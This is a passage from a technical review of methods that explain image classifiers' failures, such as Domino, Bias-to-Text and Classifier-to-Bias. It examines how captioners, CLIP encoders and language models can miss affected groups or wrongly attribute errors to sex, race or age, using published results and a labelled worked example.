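A classifier was included only if its accuracy on the chosen slice was at least ten percentage points lower than on the rest of the data. This left 1,235 settings, of which 984 used photographs, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used EEGs.

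In the tutorial's example of a correlation slice, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a classifier to detect neckties on 30,000 CelebA images in which neckties and eyeglasses had a correlation of 0.8. The classifier was right 99.1% of the time for people without a tie, but only about half the time when those people wore glasses. Domino returned a slice of 69 images, nearly all of people with glasses and no tie. The top ten images all belonged to the planted slice, and Domino's descriptions matched it.

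Domino recovered only 36% of the 1,235 slices, though this was about 12 percentage points more than the best earlier method. For photographs, Domino ranked the slice's name, or a synonym, first among the phrases in 34.7% of rare, 41.0% of correlation and 39.0% of noisy-label settings. The name or a synonym was among the top ten phrases in 57.4%, 55.4% and 48.7% of these settings, respectively.

This was a considerable achievement for 2022, because no earlier slice discovery method had described its slices in words, and the correct name had to outrank thousands of others. But in about 60% of the photograph settings, the top-ranked phrase was wrong. Eyuboglu and colleagues do not report how many of these wrong phrases named sex, age or origin, so we cannot tell from the evaluation how often Domino wrongly attributes errors to a demographic trait. Some of its demographic descriptions were right.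 In three EEG settings, the researchers had made a seizure detector fail on young patients, and Domino returned report passages that mentioned young age.

The Domino paper also compares the method with a baseline that uses each cell of the confusion matrix as a slice. On rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, Domino's mixture model did far better than every other method, but on correlation slices the baseline was better. This makes sense, because if a classifier detects neckties by looking for glasses, nearly all its false positives will be people with glasses and no tie, so that cell needs little further sorting. The hair-colour task also involves a correlation slice, since blond hair is correlated with being a woman in CelebA. When Bias-to-Text describes all the blond people whom a classifier missed, it is describing one cell of the confusion matrix. Domino's more elaborate sorting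 may therefore bring no advantage for this standard example of demographic bias.

Eyuboglu and colleagues also tried replacing CLIP's vectors with the classifier's internal activations, which bears on the objection that Domino has no connection to the classifier's own inference. Precision among the top ten images fell by nearly 15 percentage points for classifiers trained on photographs, so using an outside model's vectors helped to find errors. The gap was much smaller for correlation slices, probably because a classifier that relies on an attribute must carry information about it. For these classifiers, CLIP was no better than BiT, an encoder that learned from images without text. Domino needs CLIP's text side to describe the slices in words, but the text side may contribute little to grouping the images.

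Later results vary widely. In 2026, Konforti and colleagues measured Domino's precision at ten at 0.53 to 0.72 on Waterbirds and 0.61 to 0.64 on CelebA, depending on the classifier. These figures are well below what Marani and colleagues had obtained two years earlier, but the tests differed in several ways. For CelebA, Konforti and colleagues had the classifier predict sex instead of hair colour. For Waterbirds, they drew the validation images from the training set, where waterbirds on land are very rare, and this probably made the slices harder to find.

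Konforti and colleagues also measured what share of the whole slice, not just its top ten images, belonged to the group it was supposed to match. For an ordinary classifier on Waterbirds, the share was 5%, although precision at ten was 0.53. On CelebA, it was 49%. Domino computes the description from a weighted average over the slice, so the ten images a user inspects may fit the known failure fairly well while the description comes largely from other images.

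### What people conclude from a slice

A slice can also mislead without a description. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023), 15 computer science students looked at slices from an object detector and wrote down where they thought it failed. The slices came from Domino, a similar method called PlaneSpot, or a random draw of errors. The students saw the top 20 images of each slice without Domino's descriptions. The researchers then collected other images that fitted each hypothesis and counted the hypothesis as correct if the detector did at least 20 percentage points worse on them.

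Of the hypotheses that participants formed from Domino's slices, 73% were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. So Domino's sorting helps people form correct hypotheses, at least about common objects such as trains and broccoli. But hypotheses that matched more of the images in their slice were no more likely to be correct. Of those that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from Domino and PlaneSpot.

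Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the methods look for errors. If a classifier gets 90% of men right, the other 10% could form a slice in which "men" fits every image, although the classifier does well on men in general. Participants also interpreted the same slice differently. All three people who saw a slice gave equivalent descriptions in only 25% of cases, and all three disagreed in 30%. A tool that returns only one phrase hides this ambiguity from the user.

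### Groups that never become a slice

In an ethics statement at the end of their paper, Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that Domino may give users a false sense of security if a classifier fails on groups that Domino does not find. They ask users to keep running standard tests on representative, accurately labelled data. They add that the encoders learned from image-text pairs from the web, so Domino "may reflect societal biases when identifying and describing slices". They also ask whether Domino is less likely to detect a classifier's failures on under-represented groups, and leave the question to future research.

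Eyuboglu and colleagues found that Domino and the other methods generally did worse on rare slices than on the other two types, whichever encoder they used. They attribute this to the small number of examples. The rare slices of photographs were mostly kinds of object, because they came from datasets with a hierarchy of labels, such as ImageNet. The results show that small groups are harder to find, but not whether Domino also finds some groups of people less often than others of the same size.

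In *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023) trained a gender classifier on a sample from FairFace, a collection of faces labeled by race, age and gender. The sample matched the racial makeup of Montana, which they give as 92.8% White, 6.4% Indian, 0.5% Asian and 0.3% Black. The classifier was right for 95.97% of White faces but only 89.97% of Black faces.

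When Zhang and colleagues ran Domino on images with the same distribution as the training data, it returned slices of the prevalent ethnic group instead of the minority groups, and none of the descriptions mentioned race. Domino usually relies on an encoder unrelated to the classifier, but that probably doesn't explain this result, because the classifier worked directly on CLIP's image vectors. They argue that this happened because Domino can find only slices present in the data.

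A rough calculation supports them. It applies the accuracies they measured to 10,000 images with Montana's proportions:

| Group | Images | Accuracy | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,280 | 95.97% | 374 |
| Indian | 640 | 94.46% | 35 |
| Asian | 50 | 93.81% | 3 |
| Black | 30 | 89.97% | 3 |

About 90% of the errors are on White faces, even though the error rate for Black faces is two and a half times as high. If Domino divides 10,000 images into 25 slices, the average slice has 400 images, so three errors on Black faces are far too few to form their own slice. The slices of White faces would help someone who wants to reduce the total number of errors, but not someone who wants to know which group the model works worst for.

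The failure was also milder than those in Domino's own 2022 evaluation. The difference between White and Black faces was six percentage points, but Eyuboglu and colleagues accepted a setting only if the difference was at least ten, so this one would have been excluded even with plenty of images.

Zhang and colleagues then ran Domino on more images, with a different distribution. This time it found some of the right slices, but its descriptions still contained no word for race. Either the phrase list had no suitable words or other phrases scored higher, and the experiment does not show which.

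This result comes from one classifier on one resampled dataset, and Zhang and colleagues report example slices rather than a failure rate. They were also presenting a competing method, which feeds descriptions such as "a photo of a [race] [age] [gender]" directly into the classifier. This is possible because CLIP puts text and images in the same space. The method correctly ranked Black faces lowest in accuracy, with a predicted accuracy of 91.34%. But the researchers had included race in its list of attributes, so it tested a suspicion they already had, whereas Domino had to find the group without such a list.

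### Missed groups and wrongly blamed groups

A missed group is one on which the classifier fails but that the explainer's output omits. A wrongly blamed group appears in the output, but the errors have another cause. Konforti and colleagues got a wrong description from Domino, "man" for women's photographs, though they had used Domino only to describe a slice that their own method had found.

A missed group is harder for the user to detect than a wrong description, which gives them something to test, such as the classifier's accuracy on men. In the FairFace example, a user would see several slices of White faces and might reasonably conclude that race was not a problem. To discover otherwise, they would have to suspect race already and have enough labelled images to compare the groups.

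Domino can miss a group at several stages. There may be too few images of the group, the encoder may not separate it from others, its slice may not be among the few that Domino returns, or the phrase list may not include a name for it. Collecting more images addresses only the first problem. CLIP's demographic associations, which other researchers have measured directly, could affect both how Domino sorts images into slices and how it names the slices.

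Domino missed more than 60% of the planted slices, most of which had nothing to do with disadvantaged groups. Such misses would be a societal bias only if they fell more heavily on some people than on others. Eyuboglu and colleagues' framework could test this by planting slices of equal size and error rate for different groups of people and comparing how often Domino finds and names each one. If recovery rates still differed, the number of images or errors could not be the cause. The FairFace test cannot rule out that cause because its minority groups were also very small.

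Preventing one mistake can make the other more likely. If every word for sex, race and origin is removed from the phrase list, Domino cannot wrongly attribute an error to race, but it also cannot name race when the classifier really does fail on a racial group. Adding many such words makes a correct description possible, but it also gives each slice more chances to match a demographic phrase by accident, especially if the list contains few phrases about lighting, pose or clothing.

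## Choosing the auxiliary models and knowing their demographic biases

Domino's phrase list for faces came from BERT, and another language model would have produced a different list. Every explainer involves similar choices. The captioner determines which features of a photograph can become keywords, and the image-text encoder determines which words count as close to which images. In some newer explainers, a language model also lists the possible causes. Researchers have measured demographic biases in all three kinds of model, but mostly in tests unrelated to explaining a classifier's errors.

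### Captioners

A caption has room for only a few details, such as that someone is a man, or old, or wearing a hat.

*Women Also Snowboard* (2018), by Lisa Anne Hendricks and colleagues, is the classic study of how captioners get people's sex wrong. Captioners of the time exaggerated the imbalances in their training data and often chose between "man" and "woman" based on the scene rather than the person. If most snowboarders in the training data are men, such a captioner tends to write "man" for a woman on a snowboard. An explainer that uses this captioner could then produce the keyword "man" when the classifier's trouble is with snow.

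Recent models do much better on clear photographs. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) tested six open vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text. The models captioned 2,130 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. Each photograph showed one person, and half of the people were men. A caption counted as an error if it named the wrong sex or both sexes. In a second test, the models saw people at work in 23 occupations and had to continue a phrase such as "the doctor and" with "his" or "her". The table gives the error rate for men minus the error rate for women, in percentage points, so a negative number means a higher error rate for women.

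| Model | Captions | Pronouns, one person in the picture | Pronouns, two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | −0.09 | −27.54 | −45.36 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | −0.09 | 13.04 | 35.91 |
| Qwen-VL | −0.94 | −2.90 | −8.89 |
| Idefics3-8B | −1.69 | −1.45 | −8.10 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.00 | −4.35 | −3.36 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.19 | 2.90 | 3.64 |

The gaps in the captions are tiny. With 1,065 photographs of each sex, 0.09 points is a net difference of one photograph. Xiang and colleagues also used a smaller set of 119 men and 119 women, where the gap reversed direction for three of the six models, and they warn against judging a model by a single dataset. The warning is sensible, but each reversal depends on a gap of 0.84 points, or one photograph, in the smaller set.

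The measure is also lenient. A caption with no gendered word counted as correct, so a model that always wrote "person" would make no errors. A model that used the wrong gender for a tenth of the men and a tenth of the women would show no gap between the two groups.

MiniCPM and Phi-3.5 look almost perfect as captioners, but in the pronoun test they are very biased, in opposite directions. This is probably partly because a captioner can write "person" when the picture is unclear, whereas the pronoun test forces a choice. The test's prompt also names the occupation, which invites a stereotype. Some explainers are more like the pronoun test because they make a model choose a value for every attribute of every image, so good captioning results are weak evidence that a model will be unbiased in those explainers.

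The prompt can also affect a model's bias. Users often include a few sample images with captions to show the style they want. When all eight samples showed women, MiniCPM's gap in the one-person pronoun test went from 27.5 points against women to 27.2 points against men. In captioning, the shifts were smaller but mostly went in the same direction. The standard scores for caption quality barely changed, so someone who checked only those would miss the shift in bias. Choosing samples that resembled the image did not help, since they came from a pool with twice as many men as women. Replacing the sample photographs with synthetic ones reduced the bias in most models.

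Instructions can also determine which traits a caption mentions. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025), an explainer discussed below, prompts its captioner to describe the "ethnicity features and age features" of any person in one short sentence. A captioner prompted this way will mention ethnicity where another might have mentioned a hat or poor lighting.

Race is harder for these models than sex. Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, tested six models that fill in a masked text over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. On faces from FairFace, the models' accuracy was close to zero for under-represented racial groups, and some model families leaned towards one sex and some towards the other. This was a recognition test, and such a model might not mention race at all in free captions. But instructions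 like those in DEXTER would require it to name an ethnicity, and it would probably often name the wrong one.

A model's error rate for race depends a good deal on whose labels count as correct, because people don't always agree on the right label. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) had two people label the race or ethnicity and the sex of the people in 648 images, and compared their labels with those of a trained model. For race or ethnicity, the two annotators' agreement with each other was 0.654 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their average agreement with the model was nearly as high, at 0.638.

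In the same comparison, the model never labelled as female someone whom the annotators had labelled as male, or the reverse. But it sometimes assigned a sex from clothing when most of the person was hidden and the annotators had answered "unclear". The model produces labels, not captions, but its results show that the behaviour found in 2018 has not disappeared. Pictures of half-hidden people are also harder for most classifiers, so they are probably more common among the errors that an explainer captions than in a benchmark of clear photographs.

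Descriptions of clothing can also introduce references to origin. One sample caption published by Girrbach and colleagues describes a speaker at a podium wearing "traditional Middle Eastern attire". The phrase describes the clothes accurately, but a keyword extractor could still return "Middle Eastern" for a group of such images.

Captioners' mistakes about objects affect demographic attributions indirectly, because words for objects can displace words like "man" from the keyword list. Atabuzzaman and Thomas had ten models describe 500 COCO images. The share of captions that mentioned at least one object not in the image ranged from 23% for the best model to 58% for the worst.

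### Image-text encoders

Unlike a captioner, which can leave a trait out, an encoder gives every word some similarity to every image, and its biases are differences in those similarities. If "nurse" is more similar to photographs of women than to photographs of men, the encoder has linked the occupation with a sex, regardless of those people's actual jobs.

Researchers had long suspected that such links come from the training data, but they had no demographic labels for datasets of hundreds of millions of images. Girrbach and colleagues produced these labels for LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images used to train several open versions of CLIP. They first ran a detector to find people in the images. Three vision-language models then labelled samples of these people, and the researchers kept mainly the samples on which all three agreed. They used these examples to train one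 classifier for perceived sex and one for perceived race or ethnicity, then applied both to about 200 million people.

About 42% of the people were men and 35% were women. White people were the largest racial group at about 28%, roughly four times the next largest, but the classifier found no clear sign of race for more than half of the people.

The researchers then searched the captions for 63 crime-related words and checked which groups appeared more often in the matching images than in the whole dataset.

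| Group | Change in share among images with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

The share of people perceived as Middle Eastern was about three times as high as in the whole dataset. A word count does not distinguish suspects from victims, police officers or actors, but an encoder learns from the same pairs of images and captions, also without labels for these roles.

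To see whether the imbalances carry over into models, Girrbach and colleagues compared two numbers for each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner". The number for the dataset was the share of women among images whose caption contains the word, counting only images that show just women or just men. The number for the model was

d(c) = (mean cosine of c with images of women − mean cosine of c with images of men) / standard deviation of the cosines over all these images.

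A positive d(c) means that CLIP places the word c closer to women. The correlation between the two numbers was 0.75 to 0.84, depending on which photographs represented men and women, so a straight line explained 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's bias. The pattern held for 12 versions of CLIP. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, a straight line explained 63% and 64% of the variation in how often the model generated a woman.

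This is strong evidence that CLIP's links between words and sex follow the captions, but it does not mean that the data cause 60% to 70% of the bias and the model causes the rest. A model that doubled every imbalance in its training data would still produce a perfectly straight line, so the figure cannot separate copying from amplification. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the remainder to indirect links between words, nonlinear effects or amplification by the model. Fitting a curve instead of a line explained only one to three percentage points more. Settling this would require retraining CLIP on altered data.

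The labels may also be biased, because other models made them. The researchers acknowledge this and tried to limit it by requiring three models to agree, but agreement does not remove a mistake that all three share. If all three label a blurred figure in a nurse's uniform as a woman, the dataset will look more skewed than it is, and CLIP is probably biased in the same direction.

The comparison was inconclusive for race because too few of the words occurred often enough with people who are not white. The crime-word figures therefore describe the captions, and the study does not show that CLIP learned the same associations. But Girrbach and colleagues cite earlier work in which such models sometimes put images of men into crime-related categories. In that work, training on a version of the dataset with two billion pairs made the bias worse, so a larger dataset does not guarantee a fairer encoder.

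Someone choosing an encoder can at least prefer one whose training data are public. OpenAI has not released the data it used to train the original CLIP, so outsiders cannot repeat this comparison for that model. The correlation was higher when the probing images came from LAION itself than when they came from two other sets, so a published bias score may not carry over to the photographs that a particular classifier gets wrong.

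### Asking a language model for likely causes

Bias-to-Text and Domino begin with a classifier's errors and look for words that fit them. Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues (2025), in *Classifier-to-Bias*, begin with words and then look for errors. Their method needs no labelled images, which makes it attractive to someone who has downloaded a classifier and knows only what it is for. It has four steps:

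1. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, receives a description of the task and the name of one class, such as "smiling". It lists attributes that might affect the classifier, each with its possible values, for example lighting that is bright, dim or shadowed.
2. The language model writes a short caption for each combination of the class and a value, such as a smiling person in dim light.
3. A search engine, or CLIP with a collection of 12 million web images, retrieves 20 images for each caption.
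4. The audited classifier labels the images, and the method compares its accuracy across the values of each attribute.

The bias score of a value is the classifier's accuracy on images with that value minus its average accuracy across the other values. A negative score means the classifier does worse on that value than on the others on average. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of the smiles in bright light, 80% in shadow and 70% in dim light. The score for dim light is 0.70 − (0.90 + 0.80)/2 = −0.15.

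In their main experiments, Guimard and colleagues count a bias as detected when the score reaches 0.05 in either direction. That threshold is very low for 20 images, because a single image changes the accuracy by 0.05. If a classifier were right 80% of the time for both values of an attribute, chance alone would produce a difference of at least one image in about 84% of comparisons. Any attribute the language model proposes, including age or skin tone, therefore has a good chance of being counted as a bias even if it doesn't affect accuracy.

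They tested the method on FaceXFormer, a model that recognises the 40 attributes in CelebA. For each attribute, they treated the other 39 as possible biases and used CelebA's labels to find which ones changed the accuracy by more than five points. They did the same with ImageNet-X, which labels ImageNet photographs for 16 factors such as pose. The table shows how many of these known biases each method found.

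| Data and method | Found, right direction | Found, wrong direction | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, Bias-to-Text | 4.5% | 3.1% | 92.3% |
| CelebA, Classifier-to-Bias with Bing | 12.3% | 6.9% | 80.8% |
| ImageNet-X, Bias-to-Text | 2.4% | 2.2% | 95.4% |
| ImageNet-X, Classifier-to-Bias with Bing | 7.8% | 8.5% | 83.7% |

Classifier-to-Bias found about three times as many known biases as Bias-to-Text, even though Bias-to-Text used labelled data. But it often got the direction of the bias wrong, which for a demographic attribute would mean reporting that the classifier fails on the young when it fails on the old. On CelebA, the direction was right for about 64% of the biases that Classifier-to-Bias found. On ImageNet-X, where the classifier was a ResNet-50, it was right slightly less than half the time, which is no better than chance.

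Most of the misses happened in the first step. According to the supplement to *Classifier-to-Bias*, the language model had proposed only about 29% of the known biases on CelebA and 33% on ImageNet-X. This is less serious than it sounds, because CelebA's labels include details such as an oval face or a pointy nose, which few people would suggest either. About 68% of the biases the method detected on CelebA had no counterpart among the labels. Guimard and colleagues count these as new discoveries and confirmed some of them by other means. Many of the others may be noise, because the threshold was only one image.

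The retrieved images are another weak point. A separate vision-language model was used to check whether each image showed both the intended class and the intended value. For faces, 46% of the images from Bing and 42% of those that CLIP retrieved from the web collection passed this check. The checking model is itself imperfect, with an accuracy of 76.5% on CelebA's attributes. Still, a score for smiling people with dark skin could easily come from a set in which most images show something else.

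One of FaceXFormer's strongest negative scores arose because the classifier recognised "attractive" less often in images retrieved for dark skin. This may be a real and serious bias, but the score cannot be used to separate the classifier's bias from the retrieval system's. No person had judged whether the people in those images were attractive. They counted as attractive because the search engine or CLIP had returned their images for a caption with that word.

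Guimard and colleagues concede much of this. They write that language models have limited knowledge and their own biases, and may invent things, propose irrelevant causes or miss causes that can be found only in the data. They add that the proposals depend on the wording of the prompt, and that scores become unreliable when the images do not match the captions. They also point out that some of the strongest "biases" are not biases, as when the language model proposed age as an influence on recognising whether someone is young.

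### Do the proposals lean towards sex, race and age?

The best evidence is a handful of sample lists in the same supplement. Guimard and colleagues gave three language models the same prompt about the class "smiling":

| Language model | Attributes proposed | Demographic ones |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | cultural background, age |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | skin tone, age |
| Phi-3 medium | 6 | skin tone, age |

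The other proposals were mostly lighting, pose, image quality, accessories and facial hair. None of the three lists includes sex, though facial hair is a proxy for it. The list that the method used for "brown hair" did include sex, along with skin tone and age, among its ten attributes.

Demographic traits appear in every list but make up a minority of each. The language models may have repeated them from the task description, which names age, gender and skin tone as things that face classifiers identify, so their presence doesn't show that the models lean toward such traits. A fairer test would remove those words, run the prompt many times for many classes, and count how often demographic traits appear.

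The three models agree closely, which suggests that swapping one for another would not change the list much. Rewriting the task description might change it more. A user can mention age in the description to check whether a classifier fails on older people, but has to leave it out to see what a language model suggests unprompted.

### HiBug2, DEXTER and GH-ESD

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses GPT to build a catalogue of attributes for a dataset, covering the main object, the background and the image as a whole. It finds some of these attributes by showing the model pairs of images and asking how they differ. The model then gives every image a value for every attribute, and the program searches for combinations on which the classifier does badly. The catalogue and the search are the same for every classifier on that dataset. The program uses a classifier's performance only to rank the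 combinations.

Asking separately about backgrounds and image quality is a good idea for photographs of people, because it lists causes such as poor light beside traits of the person. Its weakness is that it produces many combinations. HiBug2 keeps any combination with at least ten images, and in a group of ten, one more error lowers the accuracy by ten points. *GH-ESD* tested HiBug2 on its benchmark of object-detection errors and found that 36% of the 3,666 slices it returned matched a failure that experts had defined. With that many slices, some that combine age or sex with another attribute will look bad by chance.

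DEXTER constructs its explanation from generated pictures and uses no photographs. It searches for a prompt that makes Stable Diffusion generate pictures to which the audited classifier responds strongly for a given class. BERT supplies the words of the prompt. GPT-4o mini captions 50 of these pictures and then turns the captions into a written report.

Carnemolla and colleagues tested this on a classifier that sorts faces into two age groups, 20 to 29 and 50 to 59. They had trained it on data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. The report on the younger group lists skin tone first, idealised facial features second, and a slight over-representation of men third. The researchers had deliberately introduced only the third.

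Nobody tested the remark about skin tone, so it may still be true of the classifier. The captioning instructions called for ethnicity and age but did not mention sex, which makes the order of the list less surprising. But the same instructions led to no complaint about skin tone for a classifier trained on balanced data, so they cannot be the whole explanation. The pictures came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one of the two versions in which Girrbach and colleagues measured links between words and sex, and a bias in the generator could also have affected the report.

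The evaluation of DEXTER does not resolve this. People who knew how the researchers had skewed the data gave the reports on this group an average of 4.2 out of 5, even though the planted bias came last. The reports also had a similarity of 0.92 to reports based on the real training images. But the same models had captioned those images and written those reports, so any leaning towards ethnicity would appear in both. To check whether biases in BERT or Stable Diffusion pass into the output, Carnemolla and colleagues added misleading words to the initial prompt, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", and DEXTER still recovered the right features. But a misleading word like "lion" is rather different from a learned association between skin tone and youth, because the classifier itself penalises pictures of lions.

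GH-ESD combines a language model's hypotheses about failures with patterns from the data. Gemini 2.5 Pro lists likely failures from a description of the task. In parallel, a vision-language model captions a sample of images, and a language model extracts recurring attributes from the captions. GH-ESD then estimates how well each object or image fits each hypothesis by comparing the weight a vision-language model gives to "yes" and "no". It keeps a hypothesis only if errors become more frequent as the fit improves.

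On the object-detection benchmark, precision among the top ten examples was 0.62 with the language model's proposals alone, 0.21 with the patterns from the data alone and 0.73 with both. The language model's general knowledge contributed more than the data, at least for failures such as a bicycle half hidden behind a person. Only 14% of the patterns came from both sources, which is a good reason to combine them.

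GH-ESD also reached a perfect score on Waterbirds and on the hair-colour task in CelebA, but these results mean less than they seem to. The Waterbirds task description states that the birds have been cut out and placed on different backgrounds, which nearly reveals the answer. The CelebA description asks the language model to consider blond hair along with "various attributes of the person", which steers the proposals towards the person and away from the photograph. The link between blond hair and women in CelebA is also so well known that it was probably in Gemini's training data.

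The yes-or-no step has its own bias. GH-ESD uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B for it, and Atabuzzaman and Thomas found that this model recognised only 66% to 75% of the objects that were present, although it rarely reported an absent one. Such a model would miss some of the images that fit a hypothesis. It would matter a great deal for a demographic attribution if the model missed hats more often than beards, but the overall recognition rate doesn't show whether it does.

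### Proposing causes or mining them

Guimard and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary, and the earlier FairFace example supports this view. Domino missed the classifier's weakness on Black faces in a sample with very few of them, but a method that proposes race as a possible cause can then collect more images of Black faces.

Hypotheses proposed by a language model can also miss causes of failure. A language model probably wouldn't suggest "cave" as a reason for missing wardrobes, yet Bias-to-Text found the word in the captions. GH-ESD likewise notes that automatically generated hypotheses may be incomplete, because the possible failures of a deployed model are open-ended.

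The approaches also differ in how they test a demographic word. Bias-to-Text checks a word against the same errors whose captions supplied it, which makes the word more likely to pass. In Classifier-to-Bias, the language model chooses the word without seeing any errors, and the classifier could in principle pass the test. This is fairer only if the test images show what they are supposed to show and there are enough of them. At present, more than half of the images don't show what they should, by the researchers' own check, and 20 images per caption is too few.

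### What a different model can change

Replacing an auxiliary model can make a large difference in some roles and almost none in others. GH-ESD tested this on NICO++, a dataset of animals, plants and vehicles in various surroundings. Precision stayed between 0.67 and 0.69 when GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Gemini as the source of hypotheses. Precision varied more with the model that matches images to hypotheses, from 0.51 with SigLIP, an image-text encoder, to 0.71 with GPT-4o. For that task, money was better spent on the matching model. The dataset has no human classes, so the result may not hold for descriptions of people.

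The pronoun test suggests that it is worth choosing the model carefully for photographs of people. If the model must assign a sex to every image, Qwen3-VL is a better choice than MiniCPM, whose gaps were roughly ten times as large. Another option is a captioner that uses "person" whenever possible. This prevents some failures from being wrongly attributed to sex, but it also hides failures that are related to sex, much as OFA failed to produce "man" for the blond people whom the hair-colour classifier had missed.

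A bias measured in a component does not show that a particular description is wrong. For example, the encoder behind the keyword for the blond men very likely links some words to men and others to women, as every version of CLIP that Girrbach and colleagues tested does. But the classifier's failure on blond men also shows up with CelebA's own labels, which involve neither a captioner nor an encoder. The failure is also far too large to be explained by a gap of one or two points in how often captioners mistake a person's sex.

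A correlation over 2,261 words also does not show how CLIP treats one word on one set of misclassified faces. To test whether the measured bias affects a particular explanation, someone would have to keep the classifier's errors fixed, replace a biased component with a less biased one that is otherwise equally good, and see whether the demographic words disappear. The studies described here measured bias in captioners and encoders without an explainer, so they cannot provide that comparison.

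Nor does an accurate component guarantee a correct description: the captioner was probably right about the man in front of the wardrobe.

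## How an explainer comes to blame a demographic trait wrongly

If an auxiliary model associates short hair with the word "man", a classifier that performs poorly on people with short hair can appear to perform poorly on men. Kim and colleagues introduced the CLIP score partly to keep a captioner's biases out of the keywords. Simple algebra shows which biases the score can remove.

### What the subtraction removes

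Suppose that the similarity CLIP computes between a photograph x and the word "man" has three parts:

sim(x, "man") = c + a · man(x) + b · short(x).

Here man(x) is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and short(x) is 1 for a person with short hair and 0 for anyone else. The constant c is the similarity that "man" has with every face. The weight a is the part that depends on sex itself. The weight b is a leak, the similarity that short hair adds for men and women alike. Real similarities depend on many more features, whose effects don't simply add up, but two features are enough to show the problem.

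The CLIP score averages this similarity over the misclassified photographs and subtracts the average over the correctly classified ones:

s("man") = a · (M_wrong − M_correct) + b · (H_wrong − H_correct).

M is the share of men in each set and H is the share of people with short hair. The constant c cancels, so a model that attaches "man" equally to every face doesn't distort the score. The leak cancels only if short hair is equally common in both sets, which is unlikely if short hair makes the classifier more likely to fail.

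Now take a classifier that gets 800 of 1,000 portraits right and 200 wrong. Men make up 30% of both sets. Short hair appears in 60% of the errors but only 20% of the correctly classified portraits. Let a = 4 and b = 3, in the units of the published tables. Then

s("man") = 4 × (0.30 − 0.30) + 3 × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0 + 1.2 = 1.2.

"Man" passes the cut-off of roughly 1.0, with almost the same score as in the hair-colour example, but this classifier is right for 80% of the men and 80% of the women. These counts would produce that result:

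| People | Hair | Portraits | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | short | 84 | 36 |
| Men | longer | 216 | 24 |
| Women | short | 196 | 84 |
| Women | longer | 504 | 56 |

The classifier misses 43% of people with short hair and 11% of the others, whatever their sex. The score of 1.2 has a standard error of about 0.18, so it is more than six standard errors from zero and would pass any ordinary significance test. Collecting more portraits of the same kind would make the score more precise but would not correct the keyword.

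The example is artificial in that equal shares of the men and women (28%) have short hair. CLIP would have learned to link short hair with men from other pictures, where the two do go together. In most real collections, more men than women have short hair, so a classifier with this weakness would also do worse on men. "Man" would then be correctly associated with the classifier's errors, but the leak would inflate its score.

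A leak can also hide a real failure. Suppose men make up 55% of the errors and 30% of the correctly classified portraits, but short hair is 20 percentage points less common among the errors than among the correct portraits. The score is then 4 × 0.25 − 3 × 0.20 = 0.4, so the cut-off removes "man", even though, with 200 errors and 800 correct portraits, the classifier would be right for 69% of the men and 86% of the women.

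With more than two features, the score is a sum of such terms, one for each cue that CLIP connects with the word. These cues could include make-up, jewellery, hats, beards and clothing. Five cues, each with a weight of 1 and a difference of 20 points, would also bring "man" to 1.0, and none would stand out.

In the first example, the phrase "short hair" would probably score higher than "man". If CLIP gave the phrase a weight of 5 for short hair and 0 for sex, its score would be 5 × 0.40 = 2.0. But Bias-to-Text scores only words that appear in the captions. Captioners may leave out short hair, as one did for the generated pictures of blond celebrities, and then the phrase that would have corrected the explanation is not scored.

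### How much of a real score could be a leak?

Nobody has published values for a and b, but we can estimate what the hair-colour example requires. Konforti and colleagues count 182 blond men and 2,874 blond women in CelebA's validation set. The classifier missed about 14% of these people, or roughly 430. If it recognised 41% of the blond men, as a classifier with ordinary training did in Sagawa and colleagues' test, it missed about 107 men and 322 women.

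About three quarters of the people in the set that "man" is supposed to describe were probably women. This does not make the keyword wrong, because men were still greatly over-represented, making up about 25% of the errors and 3% of the correctly classified blond people. That difference of 22 percentage points would produce the printed score of 1.22 on its own only if *a* were about 5.5. If *a* is 4, sex accounts for about 0.9 of the score and other cues for the remaining 0.3. In that case, one of the best-documented biases in the field would have fallen below the cut-off without leaks.

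This calculation shows that a score slightly above 1.0 can come entirely from sex, partly from sex or, as in the invented example, not from sex at all. It doesn't give the true value of a. The neighbouring entries in the list add little evidence of a gender bias. "Actress" scores −1.28, nearly the opposite of the score for "man", and "model and actress" scores about −1.0, but all three phrases probably measure the same direction in CLIP's space. A leak that raises the score for "man" is therefore likely to lower the score for "actress" as well.

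### Checking a word against the captions that supplied it

Bias-to-Text also reports a subgroup accuracy next to each score, but it uses the captions to define the subgroup. A captioner that misuses the word therefore also puts the wrong people in the group, so the accuracy is not an independent check on the score.

Suppose the captioner in the invented example writes "man" for everyone with short hair and for nobody else. It then uses the word for 280 people, of whom 196 are women. The classifier missed 120 of the 280, so the accuracy for "man" comes out as 57%, when the true figure for men is 80%. Less extreme captioners would give these results with the same classifier and the same portraits:

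| People whom the captioner calls "man" | Portraits | Missed | Accuracy for "man" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men, no women | 300 | 60 | 80.0% |
| All men and a quarter of the short-haired women, chosen at random | 349 | 81 | 76.8% |
| All men and all short-haired women | 496 | 144 | 71.0% |
| Everyone with short hair, nobody else | 280 | 120 | 57.1% |

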